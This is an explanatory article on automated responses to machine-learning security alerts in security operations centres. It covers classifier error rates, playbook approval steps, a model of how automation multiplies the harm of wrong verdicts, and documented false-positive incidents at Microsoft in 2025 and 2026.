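# Automated response to machine-learning security alerts: how playbooks enlarge model errors, and when a person should approve

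## How alerts, classifiers, analysts and playbooks fit together

Automated alert response uses software to act on signs of a cyberattack without a person carrying out each step. The software might cut a laptop off from the network, disable a user's account, block an internet address, or close a case as harmless. The security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, is responsible for this work. SOCs often receive more alerts than their staff can investigate, and for about a decade researchers and vendors have applied machine learning to the backlog. Once a model can classify an alert and a platform can act on the result, someone has to decide which actions still need a person's permission.

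*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides a SOC's work into detection, analysis and response. Detection produces alerts. Analysis begins with triage, the first examination of an alert to decide whether to close it, investigate it or respond. Response starts with containment (restricting a machine, account or address to stop an attack from spreading), followed by removing the attacker and restoring systems. The most junior analysts usually do triage and pass harder cases to more experienced colleagues. Most of the machine learning in a SOC is meant to take over triage.

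### One login, from log entry to response

Imagine an accountant who always signs in from one office in Leeds. At 02:10 on a Saturday, someone signs in to her account from another country, using the correct password and a device her employer has never seen. Either somebody has stolen her password or she is on holiday with a new laptop, and there isn't enough information in the login alone to tell which.

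Her employer's identity service, which checks passwords and controls access to email and files, logs the account, time, network address and device. In Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, a classifier also scores the login as it happens. A classifier is a trained model that assigns an event or alert to a class such as malicious or benign, usually with a score. Microsoft describes sign-in risk as the probability that a request does not come from the account's authorised owner, and sorts it into low, medium and high. It can rate unfamiliar login details at any of the three levels, depending on how far they depart from the user's habits. It always rates a password that it has found in a leak as high risk.

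The risk level can trigger a response before the SOC knows about the login. An administrator can set an access policy that requires a second proof of identity or a new password whenever a login reaches a chosen risk level.

Microsoft runs slower, offline checks after the login. One of them, called atypical travel, compares the time between two logins with the time a person would need to travel between the two places. It disregards logins with an obvious innocent explanation, such as a virtual private network that makes traffic appear to come from elsewhere, and it needs 14 days or ten logins, whichever comes first, to learn a new user's habits. Results from offline checks can take up to 48 hours to reach the reports, so the risk level on the accountant's login may change after somebody has already acted on it.

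The log entry also goes to the SIEM (security information and event management), a platform that collects and analyses logs and raises alerts. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a well-configured SIEM compares activity with a baseline of the organisation's ordinary business and applies rules and filters to pick out what looks wrong. D'Haese's *Entra ID High Risk Sign-in*, a detection rule from the software company Elastic, is a simple example. It searches Entra's logs for logins that Microsoft rated high-risk and raises an alert when it finds one. The rule has no model of its own, so an analyst who treats its alert as independent support for Microsoft's rating counts the same evidence twice.

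The alert then joins the queue for triage. A second classifier may score it with more context than the first one had, such as what else the account did that night, whether the accountant's laptop has raised alerts, and how analysts closed similar cases. The system takes a given action when the score is at or above a threshold chosen by the SOC. If the threshold is 0.9 and the alert scores 0.93, the verdict is malicious. A verdict is the judgement, by a model or a person, that an alert is malicious or benign. Some products add a class between the two. Microsoft Defender, a suite for detecting attacks on computers, email and accounts, labels each piece of evidence "malicious", "suspicious" or "no threats found".

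In the last step, response, the SOC can disable the account. If the attacker has reached a company computer, the SOC can isolate that computer from the network through endpoint detection and response (EDR), the software on each computer that detects attacks.

A model can therefore be used at three stages of this path: to help raise the alert, as Entra's does; to rank or judge existing alerts; and to choose the response.

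*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on what happens after an alert is raised, and separates filtering from prioritisation. A filter removes alerts that are very likely benign before any analyst sees them, while prioritisation reorders the queue and removes nothing. The two can run on much the same software, but their mistakes have different consequences. If a ranking model misjudges the accountant's login, an analyst gets to the alert late or sometimes never, whereas a filter that makes the same mistake keeps the alert out of the queue altogether.

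Choosing the response is the most recent of the three jobs to be given to a model. Traditionally an engineer wrote the playbook's branches in advance, specifying, for example, when to disable an account. In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the consultancy Dariel, points out that firewalls and orchestration tools have acted unattended for years. He is quoted there as saying that generative AI adds the ability to gather evidence from several sources and "choose between possible actions".

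### Two routes from a verdict to an action

Most automated responses run through a SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response), which carries them out using other security tools. Engineers write these responses in advance as playbooks. Each playbook is a sequence of checks and actions that starts when a given kind of alert arrives.

A playbook can require a person's approval before it acts on a verdict. Microsoft describes an example in the documentation for Sentinel, its SIEM. The playbook handles a potentially compromised user and closely fits the accountant's case. It opens a ticket in the IT department's system and posts a message in the security team's chat channel. It then emails the details of the incident to two senior administrators, with two buttons, Block and Ignore, and waits for an answer. If the administrators choose Block, it sends one command to Entra to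 disable the user and another to the firewall. The wait is an approval step, a point at which a playbook stops until a person allows or refuses the next action. At 02:10 on a Saturday both administrators may be asleep, and whoever is using the account can carry on until one of them answers.

The other route leaves the person out. Microsoft supplies ready-made Sentinel playbooks that block an Entra user, and others that isolate a computer. The two routes can differ by only one step in a flow chart, which is partly why the choice gets less thought than it deserves.

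In Microsoft Defender, a setting can determine whether a person must approve a response. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* distinguishes full automation, in which the software acts on anything it has determined to be malicious, from semi-automation, in which some actions wait for approval. Microsoft recommends full automation. It also states that automatic attack disruption, which can contain devices and disable accounts during an attack, runs without manual approval even under semi-automation.

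Some responses are partly automated and rely on the user to confirm the activity. Sentinel's catalogue includes a playbook that sends the user a chat message to establish whether their account is compromised, and the access policy that demands a second proof of identity works similarly. Such a check delays the accountant on holiday by a minute and stops an attacker who has only her password. It takes little effort and is often good enough, but it fails if the attacker also controls her phone or her chat account.

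An action can also feed back into the scores. Zscaler's *Response Actions for Entra ID Protection* describes a playbook action that marks a user as compromised. Marking the accountant raises her risk level in Entra to high, and any access policy tied to that level can then force a password reset, block her logins or apply tighter controls. An administrator other than the playbook's author may have written those policies, perhaps years earlier.

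A playbook can also act on a model's benign verdict by closing the alert without a person reading it, which is called automatic closure. No one loses access, so nobody complains, and a mistake can stay hidden for a long time.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a benign event judged malicious, and a false negative is a malicious event judged benign. How many of each a SOC gets depends on the classifier and on the base rate, which is the share of examined events that are malicious. People tend to underestimate how much the base rate matters.

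Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large operational environment in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts had links to true attacks. Take that as the base rate for 100,000 alerts, and suppose a classifier that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign alerts. (The 90% and the 1% are invented for the example.) The counts, rounded, come out like this:

| | Malicious verdict | Benign verdict | Total |
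|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly malicious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Truly benign | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 98,991 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious events that the classifier labels malicious, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. Precision is the share of malicious verdicts that are correct, here 9 out of 1,009, or about 0.9%. Although the classifier is right about 99% of all alerts, more than 99% of its malicious verdicts are wrong.

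With recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ (the share of benign events judged malicious) and base rate $b$, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

When the base rate $b$ is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If a good filter in front of the same classifier raises the base rate to 10%, precision rises to about 91%, assuming that $r$ and $f$ stay the same, which they may not on harder alerts. A vendor's precision figure from one customer's queue is therefore a poor guide to precision in another's. The model's position in the path also matters, since a model that scores every login will normally face a far lower base rate than one that scores only alerts.

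Slankamenac suggests that a company's leadership might accept that "maybe one or two percent" of automatic actions will turn out to be false positives that someone has to reverse by hand. That means a precision of 98% or 99% among the alerts a playbook acts on. The classifier in the table is far less precise. To reach that level, the SOC would have to let playbooks act only on the highest-scoring alerts, or only on kinds of alert where attacks are common.

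Sending alerts through an analyst still isn't safe, because someone has to read those 1,009 alerts to find nine attacks. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue as at least one of three quantities exceeding what the site can tolerate: the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody reaches a decision on, and the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. The second is easy to forget when comparing people with machines, because an alert that no one opened doesn't appear in anyone's error statistics. If it was a real attack, though, the result is much the same as a false negative.

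### The 2025 guidance on SIEM and SOAR

On 27 May 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre published three documents on SIEM and SOAR, which contain the most official advice on when to automate. *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists CISA and other American and international partners as collaborators.

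The agencies see a case for automating because a SOAR platform can free staff for harder problems and, to the extent that it automates the response, match the speed of attackers who automate their own work. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre says that such a platform "will never replace human incident responders". A badly configured or maintained platform may treat regular user or system behaviour as an incident and isolate whatever is involved, which disrupts services to varying degrees. In the edition for executives, the Centre adds that automated actions can get in the way of the human responders, a risk that gets less attention.

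For these reasons the agencies consider SOAR usually unsuitable for immature environments, meaning organisations with no SIEM, a newly established one, or no experienced security team. They advise getting the SIEM to alert accurately before considering SOAR. One reason is that a team needs at least several weeks to establish a baseline of normal activity on its network, and if an attacker is already inside, the team may record the attacker's behaviour as normal. Even a good baseline goes out of date as staff and machines change, and a search that fails because of an outdated baseline can look like one that found nothing.

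The agencies call their recommendations generic, and their advice on automated response is indeed qualitative, with no score at which a playbook may act. They warn companies without an experienced security team against automation, which is a problem for smaller organisations. Such a company probably also has nobody awake at 02:10, so it loses most by waiting for a person. It could outsource, though the agencies caution that an external provider may miss subtle activity because it doesn't know the network. Some vendors automate anyway. Microsoft describes Defender for Business, its edition for smaller firms, as coming with full automation already on and no setting to change it. This conflicts with the agencies' advice a little less than it seems to, since quarantining a malicious file is a much milder step than disabling an account.

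### What products do unattended in 2026

By late 2026 vendors were openly selling the route without a person. What follows is mostly their own account of their products.

Blackpoint Cyber's agent comes closest to the accountant's case. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports that the company designed the agent to contain, on its own, high-confidence identity threats in Microsoft 365 and Google's equivalent, and made it generally available in July. Abstract, a SIEM vendor, announced in October that customers can attach response actions directly to detection rules. In Help Net Security's *Abstract links automated response actions directly to SIEM detection rules* (2026), the company says containment starts "the moment a detection matches". This leaves almost no steps between log entry and action, so any error in the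 rule becomes an error in the response.

SentinelOne, an EDR vendor, claims in Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* that its software now investigates alerts, reaches verdicts and executes responses, within limits that customers set. The company reports more than 8,500 critical investigations a day, but that figure doesn't measure how many actions the software took or how many verdicts were correct. At the time of the announcement, the workflow features that tie its investigations to automated responses were not yet generally available, though the company expected them to be later in the quarter.

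Microsoft announced Perception, a platform of AI agents for security work, on 17 November. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*, Perception's Alert Triage Agent is generally available, and its playbooks can start automatically when an incident meets conditions set by the customer. Security teams must approve high-impact actions, but they also decide which actions need approval, so the protection depends a good deal on how carefully each customer chooses them. Microsoft also promises that Perception logs every agent action. In an outside assessment of the preview, United Nations University found that Microsoft had documented human approval workflows. This shows how Microsoft intends the product to work, but not how well the approvals catch mistakes.

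On the same day, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) introduced vulnerability shielding, a preview feature that places temporary protections around systems that still lack a security update. The feature is on by default, and Microsoft says it applies these protections autonomously during an active attack.

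## Why a wrong verdict does more damage when a playbook acts on it

A classifier makes the same mistakes whether its verdicts go to a queue or to a playbook. A false positive in a queue takes a few minutes of an analyst's time. If a playbook acts on it, somebody loses access to a computer or an account until a person finds the mistake and undoes it.

### A bad update on 3,000 workstations

Suppose a company has 3,000 workstations, six analysts on shift, and an EDR product. At 09:00 one Tuesday, the EDR vendor sends out a new version of its model, which wrongly classifies an invoicing add-in as malicious. The IT department installed that add-in on every workstation a year ago, so all 3,000 workstations raise an alert.

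Suppose first that the alerts only join the queue. Each takes an analyst ten minutes, so the six analysts handle 36 in the first hour. Reviewing all 3,000 would take 500 working hours, but after a few identical alerts somebody will probably ask why a year-old add-in is suddenly being flagged as malware on every machine. The team can then close the rest together and report the error to the vendor. Even if they isolate all 36 machines before anyone asks, the other 2,964 employees are unaffected.

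If the same verdicts trigger a playbook that isolates each flagged machine, all 3,000 are off the network by 09:05. Releasing one by hand takes five minutes, so releasing all of them takes 250 working hours. Six analysts would need almost 42 hours each, more than five full working days, and could have examined 1,500 other alerts in that time.

Because the queue is slow, the first 36 alerts amount to a trial of the new model on about 1% of the machines, though nobody designed the queue as a safeguard.

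The damage in both cases follows from one product:

$$\text{harm} = \text{wrong actions} \times \text{harm per hour} \times \text{hours until reversal}$$

The last term is an average over all the affected machines, and it has two parts. Some time $d$ passes before anyone starts releasing machines. After that, $k$ people work through $N$ machines at $r$ hours each, and the average machine waits for about half of that work. With $h$ for the harm per hour,

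$$H = N h \left(d + \frac{N r}{2k}\right)$$

The number of wrong actions, $N$, increases the total harm in two ways. Each wrong action does harm of its own, and when people reverse actions one at a time, it also lengthens the wait for the others, so twice as many wrong actions do up to four times the harm.

In this example, each hour that a machine is isolated counts as one lost working hour, and the first machine is released after an hour.

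| What happens | Wrong actions | Average hours until reversal | Working hours lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Analysts isolate 36 machines, then notice and release them | 36 | 0.7 | 25 |
| Playbook isolates all; one command releases them all | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Playbook isolates all; staff release each in 5 minutes | 3,000 | 21.8 | 65,500 |
| Playbook isolates all; technicians visit each for 30 minutes | 3,000 | 126 | 378,000 |

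A command that releases every machine at once removes most of the damage, but the remaining damage is still more than a hundred times what the analysts caused.

The formula is crude. Harm per hour is far greater for the computer that runs a warehouse than for a spare laptop. Losing 3,000 machines at once is also worse than losing them one by one, because nobody can borrow a colleague's. An action that no one can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, has no reversal time to enter. The formula is still useful for identifying which of the three terms an automation changes.

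### How one mistake becomes many actions

Few teams today would let an AI verdict isolate 3,000 machines. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security staff by Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. Of the 40% who use AI in their SOC, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions by itself, and another 13% also let it carry out medium-risk ones. None gives it full autonomy. Only about 43 respondents therefore let AI act by itself, and because the question concerned AI tools, the survey is weak evidence about older playbooks that act on a score from an EDR product.

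**Speed** raises the number of wrong actions. Before anyone intervenes, that number is the rate of action multiplied by the time it takes to notice, up to the total number of machines. In the example, the analysts isolate 36 machines an hour, while the playbook isolates 3,000 in five minutes, a rate of 36,000 an hour. If the team noticed the pattern after half an hour instead of an hour, the analysts would isolate 18 fewer machines, but the playbook would isolate just as many because it would already have finished. Better monitoring would only shorten the wait for release. Reducing the number of wrong actions requires slowing the playbook itself, for example with a cap on actions per hour.

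**One verdict can set off several actions.** The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials as examples of automated responses, and one playbook can include all three. For the invoicing add-in, the playbook might isolate the workstation, disable the logged-in user's account, and block the internet address the add-in gets its updates from. If that address belongs to a hosting company, the block may also cut off unrelated websites on the same server.

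This raises all three terms. There are more wrong actions, and each hour does more harm because an employee whose workstation is isolated can still work by phone, but not if their account is also disabled. Reversal takes longer because the three actions have to be undone in three tools, often by three teams. An analyst may release the workstation and close the ticket while the employee still can't log in. Other automation can add more to undo, as when marking a user as compromised triggers an access policy that somebody else wrote.

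How long it takes to reverse a playbook's action depends a good deal on the company. In *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*, Badlani and Bansal (2026), who work in security at the software companies Figma and Webflow, compare two companies that revoke the same credential. The mistake is trivial if software reissues credentials automatically, but they call the revocation effectively irreversible if the user has to file a support ticket and wait two business days.

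**A model repeats its error across similar machines.** Analysts also make mistakes, but they seldom all make the same one at the same time. A classifier that misjudges a program on one workstation will usually misjudge it on the others, because IT departments try to keep workstations alike.

Two classifiers with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm if one makes its errors all at once. Suppose each examines one benign program a day on each of the 3,000 machines, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The first errs independently from machine to machine, so it wrongly flags about 30 a day and seldom more than 45. The second makes no mistakes on 99 days out of 100 and flags all 3,000 machines on the remaining day, which also averages 30 a day. If staff release machines one at a time, the harm from waiting grows with $N^2$, where $N$ is the number of machines wrongly flagged that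 day. The average of $N^2$ is about 930 for the first and 90,000 for the second, so this part of the harm is nearly a hundred times larger with the second classifier.

A buyer who sees only a 1% error rate can't tell whether the wrong actions will come a few at a time or many at once. Slankamenac thought a company's leadership might accept one or two per cent of automatic actions being wrong, which is reasonable if the errors come a few at a time. Buying everything from one supplier makes many errors at once more likely, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that relying heavily on a single vendor's products may create a single point of failure that is costly to fix.

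**Enrichment checks can confirm the mistake.** Because classifiers make mistakes, many playbooks look up more information about an alert before acting, a step called enrichment. For example, a playbook might isolate a machine only if a reputation service, a database of known good and bad files, also lists the program as malicious. Whether this check catches a classifier's mistake depends on where the reputation service gets its verdict.

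In the previous section's table, only 9 of the classifier's 1,009 malicious verdicts were correct. Suppose a second check also catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign events, and its errors are independent of the classifier's. It would also flag about 8 of the 9 attacks and 10 of the 1,000 false positives, so requiring both verdicts would raise precision from 0.9% to about 45%. But if the second check is a reputation service that gets its listings from the same vendor's model, it flags all 1,009 events again. Precision stays at 0.9%, even though the playbook's log shows two matching verdicts for each event.

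In general, a second check multiplies the odds that an alert is malicious by

$$\frac{P(\text{check agrees} \mid \text{malicious, already flagged})}{P(\text{check agrees} \mid \text{benign, already flagged})}$$

This ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.01, or 90, for the independent check and 1 divided by 1, or 1, for the copy, so the copy adds no evidence. The dependence can be hard to see because two products with different names may license the same engine or subscribe to the same list of bad files. A database entry may also come from the verdict that the playbook is checking, as with the detection rule described earlier that only repeats Microsoft's risk rating.

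A check of this kind lets through wrong actions that a better one would stop. It also delays their reversal, because an analyst who opens the case finds several sources in agreement and has to work out why they are all wrong. For the add-in, the IT department's own installation records would be a more useful check. That check would fail if an attacker had taken over the installation system, but such a failure would not depend on the quality of the vendor's new model.

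**The action can disable what people need for the repair.** The 3,000 workstations could include the analysts' own. The team would then have to find working computers before it could release anything, which lengthens $d$. If the playbook also disables accounts, it may disable those of the administrators who could re-enable the rest, which lowers $k$. EDR products generally keep a connection to their own service open during isolation so that an analyst can lift the isolation remotely. If the misjudged program were part of that connection, technicians would have to go from desk to desk, which raises $r$, as in the last row of the table.

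Ransomware groups deliberately attack the same dependencies. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an annual summary of investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that ransomware operators in 2025 attacked backups, identity services and the systems that manage virtual machines to prevent recovery. A playbook that locks out an identity administrator by mistake can also hinder recovery, though to a lesser extent.

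### What waiting for an analyst costs

Suppose instead that the update was right and someone had put malware in the add-in. After an hour, the analysts have looked at 36 machines, and the malware is running on the other 2,964. Isolating those by hand at five minutes each would take 247 working hours. The harm formula still applies, with compromised machines in place of wrong actions and hours until containment in place of hours until reversal. In an attack, though, the number of compromised machines can keep growing during those hours.

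An analyst also has to open the alert. Recent estimates of the share of alerts that nobody investigates run from 28% to 63%, all from surveys that security vendors ran or paid for. The 28% figure is the average in Kohgadai's survey. Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) gives 42%, from a mid-2025 survey of 300 security professionals that the research firm Omdia ran for Microsoft. Two surveys give 63%. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports the 63% from the first, a survey of 1,450 people by Vectra AI (2026), which sells attack detection. The second is a Ponemon Institute survey of 649 practitioners for Crogl, which sells AI for security operations, and was covered by CIO Dive.

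Respondents were estimating their own backlogs, and they can't all have been counting the same thing. Kohgadai's median organisation receives about 100 alerts a day, while the average one in the Ponemon survey receives 4,330. "Investigated" is also a loose term. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) puts the average team in the Ponemon survey at seven people. If they investigate 37% of 4,330 alerts, each person handles about 229 a day, or about one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. Dividing one average by another gives only a rough figure, but the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Either software does much of that work or the investigations are very brief.

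The ten minutes in the workstation example are therefore generous for many teams. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, calculates that giving ten minutes to each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 full-time analysts, more than almost any team has.

Some skipped alerts are real threats. In Kohgadai's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to have put customer data, systems or the business at risk. Forty per cent had switched off a detection rule, or might, because they lacked the people to investigate its alerts. Once a rule is off, attacks that only it would have caught don't appear in any backlog.

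Even the alerts that do get attention have to wait. Kohgadai reports that an analyst takes an average of 55 minutes to pick one up (median 23) and another 75 minutes to investigate it thoroughly (median 45). CrowdStrike (2026), an EDR vendor, puts the average "breakout time" of criminal intrusions in 2025, from first access to the move to another system, at 29 minutes. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attackers began copying data out within four minutes. The average attacker therefore reaches a second system before an analyst opens the average alert. Analysts presumably take the worst-looking alerts first, so those may wait less than the average. But breakout time is counted from the break-in, which may come well before any alert, so the attacker's lead may also be longer than these figures suggest.

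Attackers can automate too. Badlani and Bansal describe JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig analysed in July 2026, in which an AI agent carried out the whole attack. When a login failed, the agent found a working alternative in 31 seconds.

Some intruders specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to a second group, which carries out the ransomware attack. Kutscher reports Mandiant's finding that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. But the pattern occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Across all those investigations, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, and in espionage cases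 the median was 122 days. In intrusions that long, the defenders' main failure is usually in detection, and a playbook that acts within seconds of an alert doesn't help during the weeks when there was no alert, or none that looked serious.

Nights and weekends make the delay worse. In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), 79% of SOCs operate around the clock. An attacker who logs in at 02:10 on Saturday and moves at the average pace CrowdStrike reports reaches a second system at 02:39. If the accountant's employer doesn't have a round-the-clock SOC, an analyst who starts work at 08:00 on Monday sees the alert almost 54 hours after the login.

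Even a SOC that never closes may be thinly staffed at night. The most common team size in the same survey is two to ten people, and keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people on 40-hour contracts, before allowing for holidays and illness. If the six analysts in the example covered the whole day and night, one person would be on duty at a time and would examine six alerts in the first hour instead of 36. Many companies use an outside provider for off-hours monitoring (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*). Someone is then available to examine the alert, though the provider may still have to wake a manager for permission to act.

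Analysts are also inconsistent, and overload makes them more so. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts who face a steady stream of poor alerts write blanket rules to suppress whole categories, skim by severity, and rely too heavily on the tool's severity score. The evidence that their judgement gets worse over a shift is mostly qualitative and comes from analysts' own reports. But a blanket suppression rule also closes alerts automatically, and one written at the end of a long night has probably been tested less than a vendor's model.

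Relying on the tool's score is the more serious habit here. Analysts' main advantage over a playbook is that their errors differ from the model's, and they lose it when they rely on the score. Crowley's 2026 survey of 444 practitioners found 79% using AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% using them within a defined workflow, and he considers an analyst who trusts a bad tool a bigger risk than the tool. Six analysts who accept the malicious label on the invoicing add-in without checking it will keep isolating 36 workstations an hour until enough employees call to complain.

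## Automated security actions that went wrong, 2025 to 2026

Security software providers made several mistakes in 2025 and 2026 comparable to the invented example of the bad update on 3,000 workstations. Most of the well-documented ones come from Microsoft and Cloudflare, which act for many customers at once and publish notices when something fails.

These errors have different origins. In a model error, a trained classifier gives a wrong verdict. In a rule error, a condition matches more than its author intended. In a signature error, something harmless fits a pattern meant to identify one particular threat. In an input error, the model or rule works as designed but receives false or missing data. Retraining a classifier, or raising the score at which a playbook acts, mainly helps with model errors, so buying a more accurate classifier after one of the other failures is probably a waste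 of money. Outsiders can rarely check the origin for themselves, so they depend on the provider's explanation.

### Two model errors in Exchange Online

In April 2025 Microsoft traced two faults in Exchange Online, its hosted email service, to machine learning. The first (EX1061430) affected messages with links to Adobe's document service. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, Microsoft said its model had marked legitimate messages as spam because they resembled messages used in spam attacks. This is an ordinary mistake for a classifier, since a good phishing message resembles a legitimate one.

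The error also produced alerts about potentially malicious clicks, according to DigitPatrox's *Microsoft fixes machine learning bug flagging Adobe emails as spam*. Exchange Online normally raises these alerts when somebody has clicked a link that later turns out to be malicious, so a SOC would have had to treat each one as a possible break-in.

The length of the incident is uncertain. TechRadar gives times of 09:04 UTC on 22 April to 11:04 UTC on 24 April, a span of 50 hours. Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status (5 degradations at 2025-05-05 08:04)* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's status list, gives a start time of 22:25 UTC on 23 April and shows the service restored by 02:56 on 24 April, four and a half hours later. Microsoft may have revised the start time as its engineers learned more.

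To correct the verdicts, Microsoft ran a process on the affected links called Replay Time Travel, which, judging by its name, reassesses past decisions. This could not undo the exposure of documents through ANY.RUN, a service that opens suspicious files and links to see what they do. ANY.RUN had noticed a sharp rise in Adobe document links arriving from Microsoft Defender, and TechRadar quotes it as counting more than a thousand files with sensitive data from hundreds of companies. It's unclear how many of these the software submitted automatically and how many came from users checking a false alert. ANY.RUN then made the analyses private, but anyone who had already copied a document still has it. Playbooks commonly submit links for analysis as an enrichment step, and few people would consider that risky.

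The second error, EX1064599, began a day after the first one ended. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that from 25 April a machine-learning model marked messages from Gmail accounts as spam and Exchange Online quarantined them. In *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, a post on Microsoft's customer forum, an administrator describes a message that reached one recipient but was quarantined for another. The Gmail error may have affected only users on certain parts of Microsoft's infrastructure, as Microsoft had said of the Adobe error. Such a fault is harder to recognise because a test message to a colleague may arrive normally.

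Microsoft fixed the problem by reverting to the previous model, which it said had "successfully remediated impact", as quoted by DigitPatrox. Until then, customers may have been able to write rules that let Gmail messages through. Hiroshima University reports that the incident began at midnight UTC on 26 April and that service was restored by the evening of 1 May, about six days later.

Reverting to an older model also loses whatever the newer one did better, and that loss is hard to see. By 5 May the university's list carried a new notice that suspected phishing messages were going to users' junk folders instead of quarantine. The notice gives no cause, and the problem may be unrelated to the reverted model. But it shows that the same service made the opposite mistake within days, taking an action too mild for the verdict.

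### A phishing rule and a malware signature

The longest of the incidents was another fault in Exchange Online, which lasted just over seven and a half days. An updated URL rule, meant to catch more sophisticated phishing, quarantined legitimate messages because of the links in them. Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026), dates the fault from 00:26 UTC on 5 February to 14:00 on 12 February.

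The available evidence suggests that an updated rule, not a machine-learning model, caused Exchange Online to quarantine legitimate emails. Microsoft's notice doesn't mention a model, and Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026) reports that the company identified the rule as the root cause. Microsoft labelled that finding preliminary, so it could have changed later. Some secondary accounts call the incident a model error, including Rankiteo's *Microsoft* (2026), which attributes it to "an overly aggressive machine learning model".

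This rule took longer to fix than either model error, although rules are supposed to be easier to repair because an engineer can read and edit them. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* gives two reasons. First, Exchange Online had labelled the messages "High Confidence Phishing", a verdict that overrides most of a customer's own allow settings, so administrators' attempts to exempt trusted senders had no effect. They could release messages one at a time, but this was slow. Second, the unblocking process itself had a problem, which Microsoft disclosed on 10 February and had to fix before it could release the quarantined messages.

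Such an override is sensible because attackers send phishing from stolen accounts that the recipient's company already trusts, and an allow setting would let those messages in. But when the high-confidence verdict is wrong, the customer can do little except wait for the provider. Microsoft says the quarantined messages should since have arrived, but a contract offer that arrives a week late may be worthless.

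The signature error began with a real attack. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that an attacker stole codes from DigiCert, a company that issues the digital certificates computers use to check that a website or program is genuine. The attacker used the codes for 60 certificates, some of which made malware look legitimate. DigiCert revoked all 60. To protect customers quickly, Microsoft added a detection for suspicious certificates to its Defender antivirus software on 30 April.

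The detection was too broad and also matched two DigiCert root certificates that had not been part of the theft. A computer relies on a root certificate to decide whether to trust the certificates issued under it. Defender reported the two root certificates as a severe infection and quarantined them. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that this disrupted trust relationships on the affected systems.

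Microsoft fixed the problem with another update to Defender's definitions, which also restored the certificates. The update was available by 4 May, and computers that installed it automatically needed no manual repair. By then, however, some organisations had mistaken the alerts for real infections and rebuilt whole systems. Underhill doesn't say how many. On those machines, people did more damage than the software had, because they rebuilt them in response to a wrong verdict and lost time that the update couldn't recover.

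### False inputs to working systems

The Entra lockouts of April 2025 most closely resemble the case of the accountant in Leeds. On Friday 18 April, Microsoft discovered that it had been storing some users' refresh tokens, which keep a person signed in without re-entering a password, in its internal logs. It invalidated those tokens as a precaution, and in doing so accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials had leaked.

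The alerts moved these accounts straight from no risk to high risk. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) quotes an administrator who saw this happen to about half a dozen users who had little in common and showed no other sign of trouble. Another administrator received an error code for a conditional access policy, which can block risky logins. The policies worked as intended but acted on false information, which did not come from a classifier misjudging anyone's behaviour.

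Microsoft's support statement and a customer's audit log give different dates for the incident. Microsoft says it sent the alerts between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), whose author was locked out, quotes an audit log that records the action on his account at 05:01 UTC on Saturday 19 April. Both sources use UTC, so time zones can't explain the difference. The simplest explanation is that Microsoft's statement has the wrong date, since the logged time would fall within Microsoft's window a day earlier. A second batch of alerts on Sunday is possible, but it wouldn't explain a lockout on Saturday.

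The alerts went out over five hours, but each lockout lasted until somebody cleared it. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) explains that a lockout could be cleared by having an administrator mark the user as safe or by resetting the user's password. It advises administrators to check when each account's risk rating last changed and to mark as safe only the accounts affected by this incident, since the same list might include an account with a real problem.

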